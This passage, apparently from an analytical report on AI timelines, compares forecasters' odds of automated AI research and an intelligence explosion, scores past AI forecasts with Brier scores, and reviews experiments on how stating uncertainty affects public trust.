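| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Software-only singularity | 10–20% within three years |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
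| Greenblatt | April 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI trains a stronger successor with no human involved | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Alexander | Undated | AI can do 90% of knowledge work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

### Chips, power and money

All these forecasters assume something about how long the supply of computing power can keep growing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists Epoch AI figures showing that the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. In Limitless' *The Scaling Era of AI is Here*, Patel argues that the computing power used for leading models can't keep growing fourfold a year beyond 2028, or 2030 at the latest, because it would run into limits on electricity, on factories that make the most advanced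 chips, and on the share of national income that anyone will spend.

Training costs can quickly outgrow the available money. If the largest training run costs $1 billion and that cost triples every year, it reaches $243 billion in five years. Greenblatt expects growth in computing power to slow within about three years, because production is limited or investors hold back, and he already sees signs of a memory chip shortage. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power in about 2028.

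Slower growth in the supply of chips would matter most to forecasts that rely on more computing power to reach automation. If AI automates research before the slowdown, it can start speeding up its own development while the chip supply is still growing quickly. If AI is slightly short of automating research when the slowdown begins, the remaining gains could take much longer. The odds of automation may therefore be higher in each of the next few years than in each year of the 2030s.

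Erdil's numbers could have this shape, assuming that a software-only singularity would bring full automation and that nothing else would bring it before 2030. If the chance of full automation is 20% over the next three years and 50% by 2040, it averages nearly 7 percentage points a year until late 2029 and under 3 points a year after that. If the chance over the next three years is 10%, the low end of his range, the average is between 3 and 4 points a year in both periods. So we can't tell from his two answers whether he thinks full automation is more likely in each of the next few years than in each later year.

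### Slow adoption and regulation

A company could have AI that does every office job long before most offices use it. Alexander calls this delay the "diffusion gap", and measures it from when AI could do 90% of knowledge work jobs to when it does half of them. He gives even odds that the gap will be shorter than ten years. Once personal computers became invaluable, they took about 20 years to spread through most jobs, and AI has so far spread faster. He thinks regulation is the strongest reason to expect a long gap, although it has delayed even Waymo, the driverless taxi company, by only about five years.

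Slow adoption is central to the view that AI is a "normal technology", which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in 2025. Narayanan defended it in a debate with Kokotajlo that June. According to Limitless' *AI DEBATE*, he argues that AI is powerful but people can control it, and that it will reshape society slowly, much as electricity and the internet did. This is mainly a claim about society, so it gives no date to compare with Kokotajlo's. AI could transform research inside one company in 2027 and still take decades to change hospitals, courts and building sites.

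The sceptics' position has since become more specific. In November 2026 Williams, who had recently interviewed Narayanan, counted him among the "responsible" sceptics. These sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly, don't predict that progress is about to stall, and see no reason in principle why machines couldn't match human abilities. Compared with Kokotajlo, they expect slower self-improvement, a more uneven and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual effects on society. Williams broadly sympathises with them, but argues that their strongest objections concern the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

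Slow adoption is a weak reason to doubt that AI will automate AI research. An AI company's staff can use its models without waiting for cautious customers or regulators, and Anthropic's staff use its models before the public does. Slow adoption could still delay research indirectly, because customers' payments help to buy chips, but the evidence so far suggests that adoption is fast. A speaker on the Epoch AI podcast said that AI was spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks didn't seem to exist in practice.

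Some limits on AI adoption are limits on what the models can do. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he grants that models are less productive at work because they learn poorly. A reader who uses AI all day in his job had told him that he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. If AI research needs the same kind of learning, this problem would slow recursive self-improvement as well as the use of AI in other jobs.

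### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments could also choose to delay automation. When Amodei published his plan for pacing AI development on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Training will now begin in January, and the company will use the time to improve security and alignment (making sure AI does what people intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. His essay also set out what he wants from AI legislation, according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

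The AI Futures Project estimated that this six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Delaying one training run holds up only part of the work. While they wait, researchers can keep improving the models they have and find better methods to use when training starts, and other companies don't have to wait at all. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain inputs, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for dangerous capabilities to be postponed by the full six weeks.

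A far larger slowdown would need an agreement between countries. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of safety work, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. People keep using AI during the slowdown, and the economy still roughly doubles every year.

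That scenario's date matches Erdil's median for full automation, but for a different reason. Erdil expects the technology to take that long, while Kokotajlo's team thinks it could come in 2027 and wants people to delay it. A survey that collected only years would count the two answers as agreement.

Forecasters also make different assumptions about a slowdown. Kokotajlo's team gives dates that assume there won't be one, and Greenblatt's April odds mostly allow for ordinary regulation but not for an aggressive attempt to stop AI development. Erdil attached no condition to his 10–20%. If he was allowing for a slowdown and Kokotajlo wasn't, they disagree less about the technology than it seems from their numbers.

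### What a betting number means

None of the odds in the table comes directly from a calculation. Erdil's 20% means roughly that he should be willing to pay up to $20 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens. It isn't a frequency, because 2027 will happen only once. Prices in an actual market for such tickets would be a poor guide to the odds, since someone who expects a catastrophe may doubt that she could collect or enjoy her winnings.

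A judgement like this can include anything the forecaster knows, such as the chance of a war or of a mistake in her own reasoning, but other people can't examine its parts separately. A reader who disagrees with Kwa's model can replace one of its eight inputs and get a new date, but with Erdil's 20% she can only ask for his reasons or check whether his numbers are consistent with each other. The difference is one of degree, because people choose a model's inputs by judgement too, and Lifland and Halstead both adjusted their model's results by hand.

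Alexander sides with Lifland over Kokotajlo on some of his numbers, partly because he agrees with Lifland more in conversation and partly because he can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of chips won't slow software progress. He also admits to "cowardly" reasons, meaning he doesn't want to stray too far from what sensible outsiders think.

Greenblatt warned that his numbers were unstable, and said he had moved towards later dates within a week just by thinking about the question again. He still gives precise figures because he expects that rounding them to the nearest 5% or 10% would make them slightly worse. This is reasonable, but the difference between his 26% and somebody else's 30% means little, while a difference between 20% and 50% is real.

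Even so, one outcome will be only weak evidence of who judged better. Suppose a reader trusts Kokotajlo and Erdil equally now, and takes their odds of an explosion before 2029 to be 50% and 20%. If it happens, she should put about 71% on Kokotajlo being the better judge. If it doesn't, she should put about 62% on Erdil.

### Why 20% can be enough

People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely than 20%. If a precaution would prevent 100 units of damage in an intelligence explosion, it is worth up to 20 units to someone who gives the explosion a 20% chance and up to 50 to someone who gives it 50%. Both should take the precaution if it costs less than 20 units, and they will disagree only if it costs between 20 and 50.

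The conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil roughly followed this pattern. According to Patel, they agreed that society needs a plan that makes sense whichever of them is right. They also agreed that if a global treaty will be needed, the United States should stop antagonising China, and that starting on this now would require fairly little sacrifice. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, which would require much more.

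The insurance calculation assumes that both people expect the same damage, but these two don't. Patel identifies another important disagreement, about how well future AI would treat people and how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice. Suppose the person who gives an explosion a 50% chance thinks it would go badly six times in ten, and the person who gives it a 20% chance thinks one time in ten. The precaution is then worth 30 units to the first person and only 2 to the second. People can therefore favor quite different precautions even when they give an explosion similar odds. They can also favor the same precautions despite very different odds, if the possible loss is large enough.

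Waiting to take a precaution can also help if clear warnings will come first, because the public and governments will then be readier to support it. One argument in the conversation was that if companies pause now, people still won't understand what is at stake. This argument for waiting is stronger under Erdil's forecast, whose median is 14 years away, than under Kokotajlo's, which may leave only months.

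According to *We could be 12 months away* (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. He already wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because he thinks the danger justifies such an expensive precaution.

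Williams reaches a similar conclusion from the sceptical side. He knows of no argument that rules out rapid self-improvement, so he thinks sceptics have to allow that they may be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. thezvi thinks both camps should reject any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, or that fails if nothing dramatic happens that year.

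## How past forecasts of AI progress have scored

We can now check many forecasts of what AI would do within a year or two, though not yet Kokotajlo's or Erdil's odds of an intelligence explosion. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who wrote a guide to AI timelines for 80,000 Hours in March 2025, compared the main groups' forecasts with 18 months of events. He found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only a little too optimistic. Todd thinks that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

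### The forecasts and the results

Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and scored his own answers alongside other people's. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd expected the best AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. The best AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

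The largest miss came from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

The table also includes an open survey that the publication AI Digest ran and Epoch AI helped to score. In it, 421 volunteers made forecasts around the start of 2025.

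| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
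| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Volunteers | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) score, end of 2025 | Volunteers | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) score, end of 2025 | Volunteers | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Volunteers | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
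| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem, end of 2025 | Volunteers | 2% | About 0.6% |

The volunteers forecast test scores well but revenue badly. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew about 4.8-fold. They also expected the public to worry more about AI than it did.

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, adding another two points gives a forecast of 6%, while doubling it again gives 8%. The gap between the two forecasts widens at every step until the score gets near the top of the scale.

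### How far to trust Todd's scoring

Todd published in October 2026, and several of the forecasts he scored were for the end of that year. This makes forecasters seem to have underestimated progress more than they did, because a judge can mark a revenue forecast too low as soon as revenue passes it, but has to wait until the year ends to mark one too high. For example, Todd suspects that his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue was too high, but he can't be sure yet. The volunteers' forecasts all had the same deadline, which had passed, and their record is more mixed.

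The choice of outcomes also affects the verdict on past forecasts. Todd mostly used test scores or revenue, while Naam used company data on real research tasks and reached nearly the opposite verdict. Both can be right, because AI is much better at tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers than at tasks without them.

Todd also has a stake in this result. He had argued since March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics had accused him of believing company hype, so a finding that most people's forecasts were too slow supports his position. But he counts his own errors, the institute wrote the panel's questions, and he doesn't always favour faster forecasts. Earlier in 2026, he wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's apparent speed-up was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run, and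 he estimated that AI was progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR published its much higher estimate 12 days after his scoring, so his list leaves out a miss that would have supported his conclusion.

Older records suggest that forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus did underestimate progress on benchmarks. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey of 352 researchers and judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

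### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. One forecast is not enough to judge this, because an event she called 30% likely can happen even if 30% was the right probability.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% rate of full hits doesn't measure calibration, because it would be excellent for forecasts made at 48% confidence and poor for forecasts made at 90%.

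Forecasts that give probabilities are usually scored with the Brier score. It is the average, over all of a forecaster's questions, of the squared difference between the probability she gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The volunteers forecast whether OpenAI would, by the end of 2025, raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas. OpenAI raised all three of the ratings that Epoch AI could score.

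| Will OpenAI raise its risk rating for... | Median probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| Models acting on their own | 65% | Yes | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 |

The volunteers' average score on the three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than they would have got by saying 50% every time. The weapons question worsened the average most, because the volunteers hadn't expected AI to give much help to people without expert knowledge. Three questions are far too few to show that the volunteers were bad forecasters. A fourth question, about persuasion, couldn't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

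Calibration doesn't guarantee a good score. Suppose half of a set of events happen, and one forecaster says 50% every time. She is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another says 80% or 20% each time and is on the right side of 50% four times out of five. He is also calibrated, but he gets a better score, 0.16, because he can tell which events are more likely.

Forecasters who give ranges can check their calibration by counting how many results fall inside them. Todd says that three of his five results did. If these were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still miss two or more out of five about 26% of the time. But the questions weren't independent. Faster progress pushed most of the results in the same direction, so the five questions are closer to one test of his forecasting than to five.

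### The AI 2027 team grades its scenario

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in February 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For example, if the scenario had a test score rising 40 points over some period and the score actually rose 26, the pace would be 0.65.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall result depended on how they averaged the 15 predictions. When they first averaged within categories such as computing power and revenue, progress came out at 58–66% of the predicted pace. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than AI's abilities. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July and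 to 70–90% by August. Kokotajlo calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent check in autumn 2025, found that six months after the scenario's publication, events were about a month behind it, or moving at roughly 83% of its pace. The scenario's descriptions were also fairly accurate, although its team admits that some were already true at publication. The scenario put one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 the leading American companies were within about two months of each other.

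The average combines very different results. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that, by the team's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. It argued that the 65% mainly reflected test scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. Todd's figures support this, as the scenario had the largest company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

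Uplift matters most to the forecast of automated research, and its grade has changed the most. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that AI was already speeding up progress by an amount the scenario had predicted for five months later. Uplift and the speed of progress should rise roughly together, so the change from far behind the scenario to well ahead of it in nine months is probably largely due to how hard both are to measure.

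### Two forecasts of the speed-up

In August, Kokotajlo's version of the team's model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. If AI was speeding up progress that much, his Brier score is about 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance happen about one time in 25, but the other members' versions gave the speed-up even lower odds.

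Nobody knows for certain that AI's contribution reached 1.7. METR's plausible range for Anthropic's total speed-up goes down to 1.3, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence. Someone who thinks it 60% likely that the contribution reached 1.7 should expect Kokotajlo's score to be 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.002, or about 0.55, which is still more than twice as bad as 0.25.

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above this, but his forecast would be about right if the true figure is at the bottom of METR's plausible range. His forecast can't be given a Brier score because he didn't state a probability for his range. According to thezvi, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with its Opus 5.5 model six weeks before METR's report.

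### Amodei's 90%

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. Critics pointed out in September that programmers were still writing much of their own code. In October, Amodei replied that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with.

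The argument is mostly about which code counts. Amodei hadn't limited his prediction to Anthropic, and for the software industry as a whole it was clearly wrong. Even at Anthropic, AI wrote just over 80% of approved code in May 2026, according to the company's later figures, and that was eight months after his six-month forecast period ended. His October statement could still be true of some teams, or if he was counting all the code that AI wrote rather than only the code that reviewers approved.

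Amodei was wrong about the date but right that the share would rise extremely fast, since AI had written only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025. His six-month prediction took 14 months to come true, which fits Todd's rule of six to 18 months, though one prediction isn't enough to establish the rule.

### What a good record is worth over a longer range

Forecasts for 2035 start from an estimate of how fast AI is improving now, which is the best reason to take the track record of short-range forecasts seriously. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when companies would have enough computing power to train AGI, and her median was in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of her inputs held up, including the rapid growth in computing power. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year,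 and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to a 3.7-fold gain and a 243-fold gain. Checking that input after a year or two would have shown that her date was too late.

Astral Codex Ten calls an old forecast's conclusion twenty years too late, but AGI hasn't arrived, so the comparison is only with newer forecasts. Those can become later again, as the AI 2027 team's did. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), the team's 2025 revisions brought its forecast closer to FutureSearch's own later date. Anyone who had judged FutureSearch's forecast by the team's would have changed their mind within months.

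The 28-year miss on mathematics is also a reason to think the same researchers' longer forecasts may be too late. Their combined date for machines that do every task better than people was 2042, 12 years before their median date for solving a famous open problem. The two figures come from different questions and different ways of averaging, but one person could not consistently hold both views.

Accuracy on short-range questions may not show whose long-range forecasts to trust. Among the volunteers, those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Results can help a reader choose between two forecasters only if the two had expected different results. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who could agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by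 decades about AGI, because Erdil considers the scores weaker evidence about it than Lifland does.

Forecasting skill doesn't always carry over from one year to the next. Cotra came third among the 421 volunteers, but in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts of AI's software skills for 2026 already looked much too conservative a month later. Todd found that superforecasters were among the slowest on AI, despite their record on world events such as elections and wars. Skill at forecasting test scores may likewise not transfer to forecasting an intelligence explosion.

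Forecasters can predict next year's AI test scores largely by extending a trend, but an intelligence explosion would break the trend. Kokotajlo has called AI 2027 more speculative than *What 2026 Looks Like*, his 2021 scenario, because AI 2027 extends trends for about two years and then has AI research accelerate sharply. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters in METR's pilot have a record of forecasting such breaks.

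Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario held up, but most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture didn't. As the scenario predicted, chatbots grew into agents, models began writing notes to themselves as they worked, and companies earned enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million. Nardo argues that politics, geopolitics and culture will increasingly shape what happens with AI, and that forecasters can't predict them by extending past trends. If a government halted a training run, for example, a forecast of when AI will automate AI research would get the date wrong even if its technical predictions were perfect.

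Hanania complains in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that forecasters were right about how fast AI would improve, but the growth and job losses haven't appeared. This is a fair objection to anyone who promised a transformed economy by 2026, but Todd says most forecasters didn't. He had himself expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while.

It is still too early to score most forecasts of AGI itself. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in an essay called *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's main predictions. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

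Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 can be scored sooner. Greenblatt put the chance at around 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, his Brier score will be 0.004, and someone who said 50% will score 0.25 (lower is better). He gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but he wishes it had defined the milestone more precisely and predicted what would happen along the way, so that people could have checked earlier.

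## Experiments on telling the public about doubt and disagreement

Forecasters who often revise their dates, as the AI 2027 team has, may fear that they will lose the public's trust if they admit doubt. Many scientists share this fear, and journalists regularly leave uncertainty out of their stories. Psychologists and economists have tested whether admitting doubt reduces trust by giving randomly chosen groups the same information in different forms and comparing what each group believed afterwards. Most of these experiments used official statistics, climate reports or inflation forecasts, though a few recent ones used information about AI.

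### A range costs little trust, a vague warning costs more

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that compared ways of admitting that a published figure might be wrong. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, the number of tigers left in India or the rise in global temperature. One group read only a central figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read the central figure and then a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. People then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

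| What people read | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and vague sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the doubt, and the small drop in trust could easily have been chance. The vague sentence lowered trust in the figure by a full point and trust in its writers by about a third of a point. The comparison doesn't only test numbers against words, though, because the range limited the possible error to about 5% either way, while the sentence let readers imagine a much larger one.

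Across the four online experiments combined, a range slightly lowered trust in the figure. About 56% of readers who saw no range trusted the figure more than the average reader who saw one did, where 50% would mean no effect. For the vague sentence, the share was about 71%. A range had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure.

Small differences in format also affected trust. In the third experiment, 1,200 people read a news story in which unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" beside that figure did not significantly reduce trust, but giving the range without the central figure did, and so did writing "±99,000". The "±" result is uncertain, because that format did not significantly reduce trust in the next experiment.

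Writers often try to signal doubt with a single word, but this did not work in these experiments. Readers who saw "an estimated 116,000" considered the figure just as certain as did readers who saw only the number, and "around" made no difference in another experiment. Most people would probably have found Kokotajlo's November 2025 forecast of "around 2030" as certain as "2030".

When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range around an unemployment figure, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was didn't change significantly. Few people know whether an error of 71,000 is large for an unemployment count. Dates may be easier to judge, because people can compare a range of 58 years with a human lifetime.

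The fourth experiment was about immigration, a divisive subject, and its sample of 1,050 people matched the British population in age, sex and region. People who disliked immigration trusted the official figures less than others did, but reading about the uncertainty affected both groups in the same way.

In October 2019, BBC News let the researchers repeat the test on its live website. Readers saw one of three versions of an article, in which unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range found the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did. The 1,531 people in the final sample had chosen to take the survey, and about three-quarters were men.

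No format in any of the five experiments raised trust significantly, so forecasters shouldn't expect readers to trust them more for publishing a range. They still have reason to publish one, because it is accurate and reduces trust only a little. Van der Bles and colleagues also point out that a small loss of trust in the figure is reasonable if readers hadn't realised it could be wrong.

All these figures described the past or present, and the evidence on future events is less reassuring. In one Covid study, cited in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, people who read a forecast of deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who read a single number. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* covers older studies of environmental health risks. In those studies, 25–49% of people took ranges as a sign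 of honesty and competence and 8–20% took them as a sign of the opposite, so averages can hide a minority who react badly.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

Many organisations express probability in words instead of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives each word a fixed meaning, such as a chance above 66% for "likely", but readers rarely know these meanings.

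Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, some slightly altered, and give the probability they thought the writers meant in each. One group saw the probabilities only as words, such as "likely". A second group could also open the panel's table of definitions, and a third saw a numerical range beside each word. The table below shows the median answers, with the first two groups combined.

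| Phrase | What the panel means | Readers without numbers in the sentence | Readers with a range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, the typical reader took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean a one-in-three chance, and a quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Adding the numerical range to the sentence cut the share of answers outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%.

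The table of definitions helped much less. Readers who could open it gave ranges that fitted the definitions completely 19% of the time, compared with 13% for readers who couldn't. Few people look things up while reading, which is a reason to doubt that the AI 2027 team helped readers much by publishing its ranges in a supplement.

The volunteers came from one campus, and some of the sentences were hard to follow. Three of the six sentences that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a second negative, such as one saying it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who lost track of the negatives would have given a high number, which could explain part of the 33%.

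*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study that found the same main result, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the panel's words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting numbers beside the words again helped, and it also made readers' interpretations more alike across languages.

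Budescu also proposed changing the definitions to match how people already use the words. When he and his colleagues drew new boundaries from American answers and tested them on Australian and British ones, about 40% of answers fell within them, compared with 26% for the panel's own boundaries. This change would help the panel, but readers would still meet different definitions in other organisations' reports. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% for the climate panel, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for 5–20%, so an event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" by their definition but only "unlikely" by the climate panel's.

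In November, Lifland and colleagues called a Superhuman AI Researcher "likely" in 2027. If they meant 60%, the word would fit NATO's definition but not the climate panel's. The typical Illinois reader would have taken it to mean 67%, but others would have understood a quite different figure. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that studies agree in criticising probability words used on their own.

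Numbers, especially very small ones, can also confuse people. According to the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a change of wording in one of the institute's 2023 surveys shifted people's estimates of the chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. Percentages work better for events with chances between about 5% and 95%, a range that includes most forecasts of automated research, than for very unlikely catastrophes.

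Readers can also disagree about a forecast because they picture different events. One of the climate sentences concerned a "large abrupt transition" in ocean currents, and Budescu and colleagues point out that people may disagree about what counts as large and abrupt. They recommend defining an event as precisely as possible before giving its probability. The term "intelligence explosion" needs a precise definition at least as much. If one reader pictures robots taking over and another pictures faster software releases, they will interpret a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion differently.

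### What happens after a forecast misses

McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, used inflation in imaginary economies to test what happens to a forecaster who turns out to be wrong, which an experiment with a single published statistic can't show. They were responding to a dispute about fan charts, which show a central forecast as a line surrounded by shaded bands of possible outcomes. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, had recommended in 2024 that the Bank of England stop using them.

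Participants saw twelve years of inflation figures and guessed the next three. They then saw a central bank's forecast, either as a single line or as a fan chart, and could change their guesses. Next they learned the real figure for the first forecast year, which differed from the bank's forecast, and revised again. Finally, they saw the bank's new forecast and revised once more. The paper's abstract gives the number of participants as 1,600, but each person went through the experiment twice and the main results use 1,598 observations, which implies about 800 people.

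Before people saw any forecast, 65% of their guesses for the final year were within half a percentage point of the bank's. The forecast raised that share to 90%, the miss lowered it back to 65%, and the new forecast raised it to only 84%. One miss reduced the bank's influence, even though the bank had made the best forecast possible with the information available.

At first, people who saw the single line made guesses about 0.03 percentage points closer to the bank's forecast than people who saw the fan chart. But after misses that took inflation away from where the bank expected it to end up, people who had seen the fan chart stayed closer to the bank's forecast, by 0.05 points on average and by 0.25 points if inflation had come in far too high. McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy.

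The reported results show that this protection was limited. Other misses moved inflation towards the bank's final forecast, and after these, the expectations of people who had seen the fan chart were slightly further from the bank's forecast than those of people who had not. Across all misses, the benefit was about 0.01 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Once the bank published its new forecast, the fan chart made no significant difference after any kind of miss.

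The bank also deserved the trust it kept, because its forecasts came from the same equations that produced the inflation figures. People who stayed close to those forecasts were right to do so. Nobody knows whether the AI Futures Project's model describes AI progress that accurately. It had nearly ruled out the speed-up that METR later found at Anthropic. A reader who learned of this miss should have trusted the model less, and a chart that kept her from doing so would have harmed her.

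Some fan charts also made people less sure of their own estimates. McMahon and colleagues asked people for a lower and an upper bound that would "almost certainly include the true value". Between 65% and 75% gave a range narrower than the span that contained the middle half of past inflation figures. A fan chart that covered 90% of outcomes widened people's ranges by about a tenth of that span, but one that covered 70% made little reliable difference. The payment rules may have exaggerated the overconfidence, because people earned more for a narrow range if it contained the answer.

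The width of the range mattered for inflation, though it had hardly mattered for unemployment. These readers could compare the range with twelve years of past inflation, and the charts stated its probability. If those two things made the difference, a forecaster who wants people to grasp how unsure she is should show a wide range, state its probability and give them something familiar to compare it with.

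### Agreement between forecasters looks like certainty

McMahon and colleagues also tested which kinds of chart people understand. They showed inflation forecasts in several formats to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including economics students, financial journalists and central bank staff. A dot plot had one dot for each of nine forecasters. A speedometer showed the forecast as a needle on a dial marked with probabilities. These are the results for the public.

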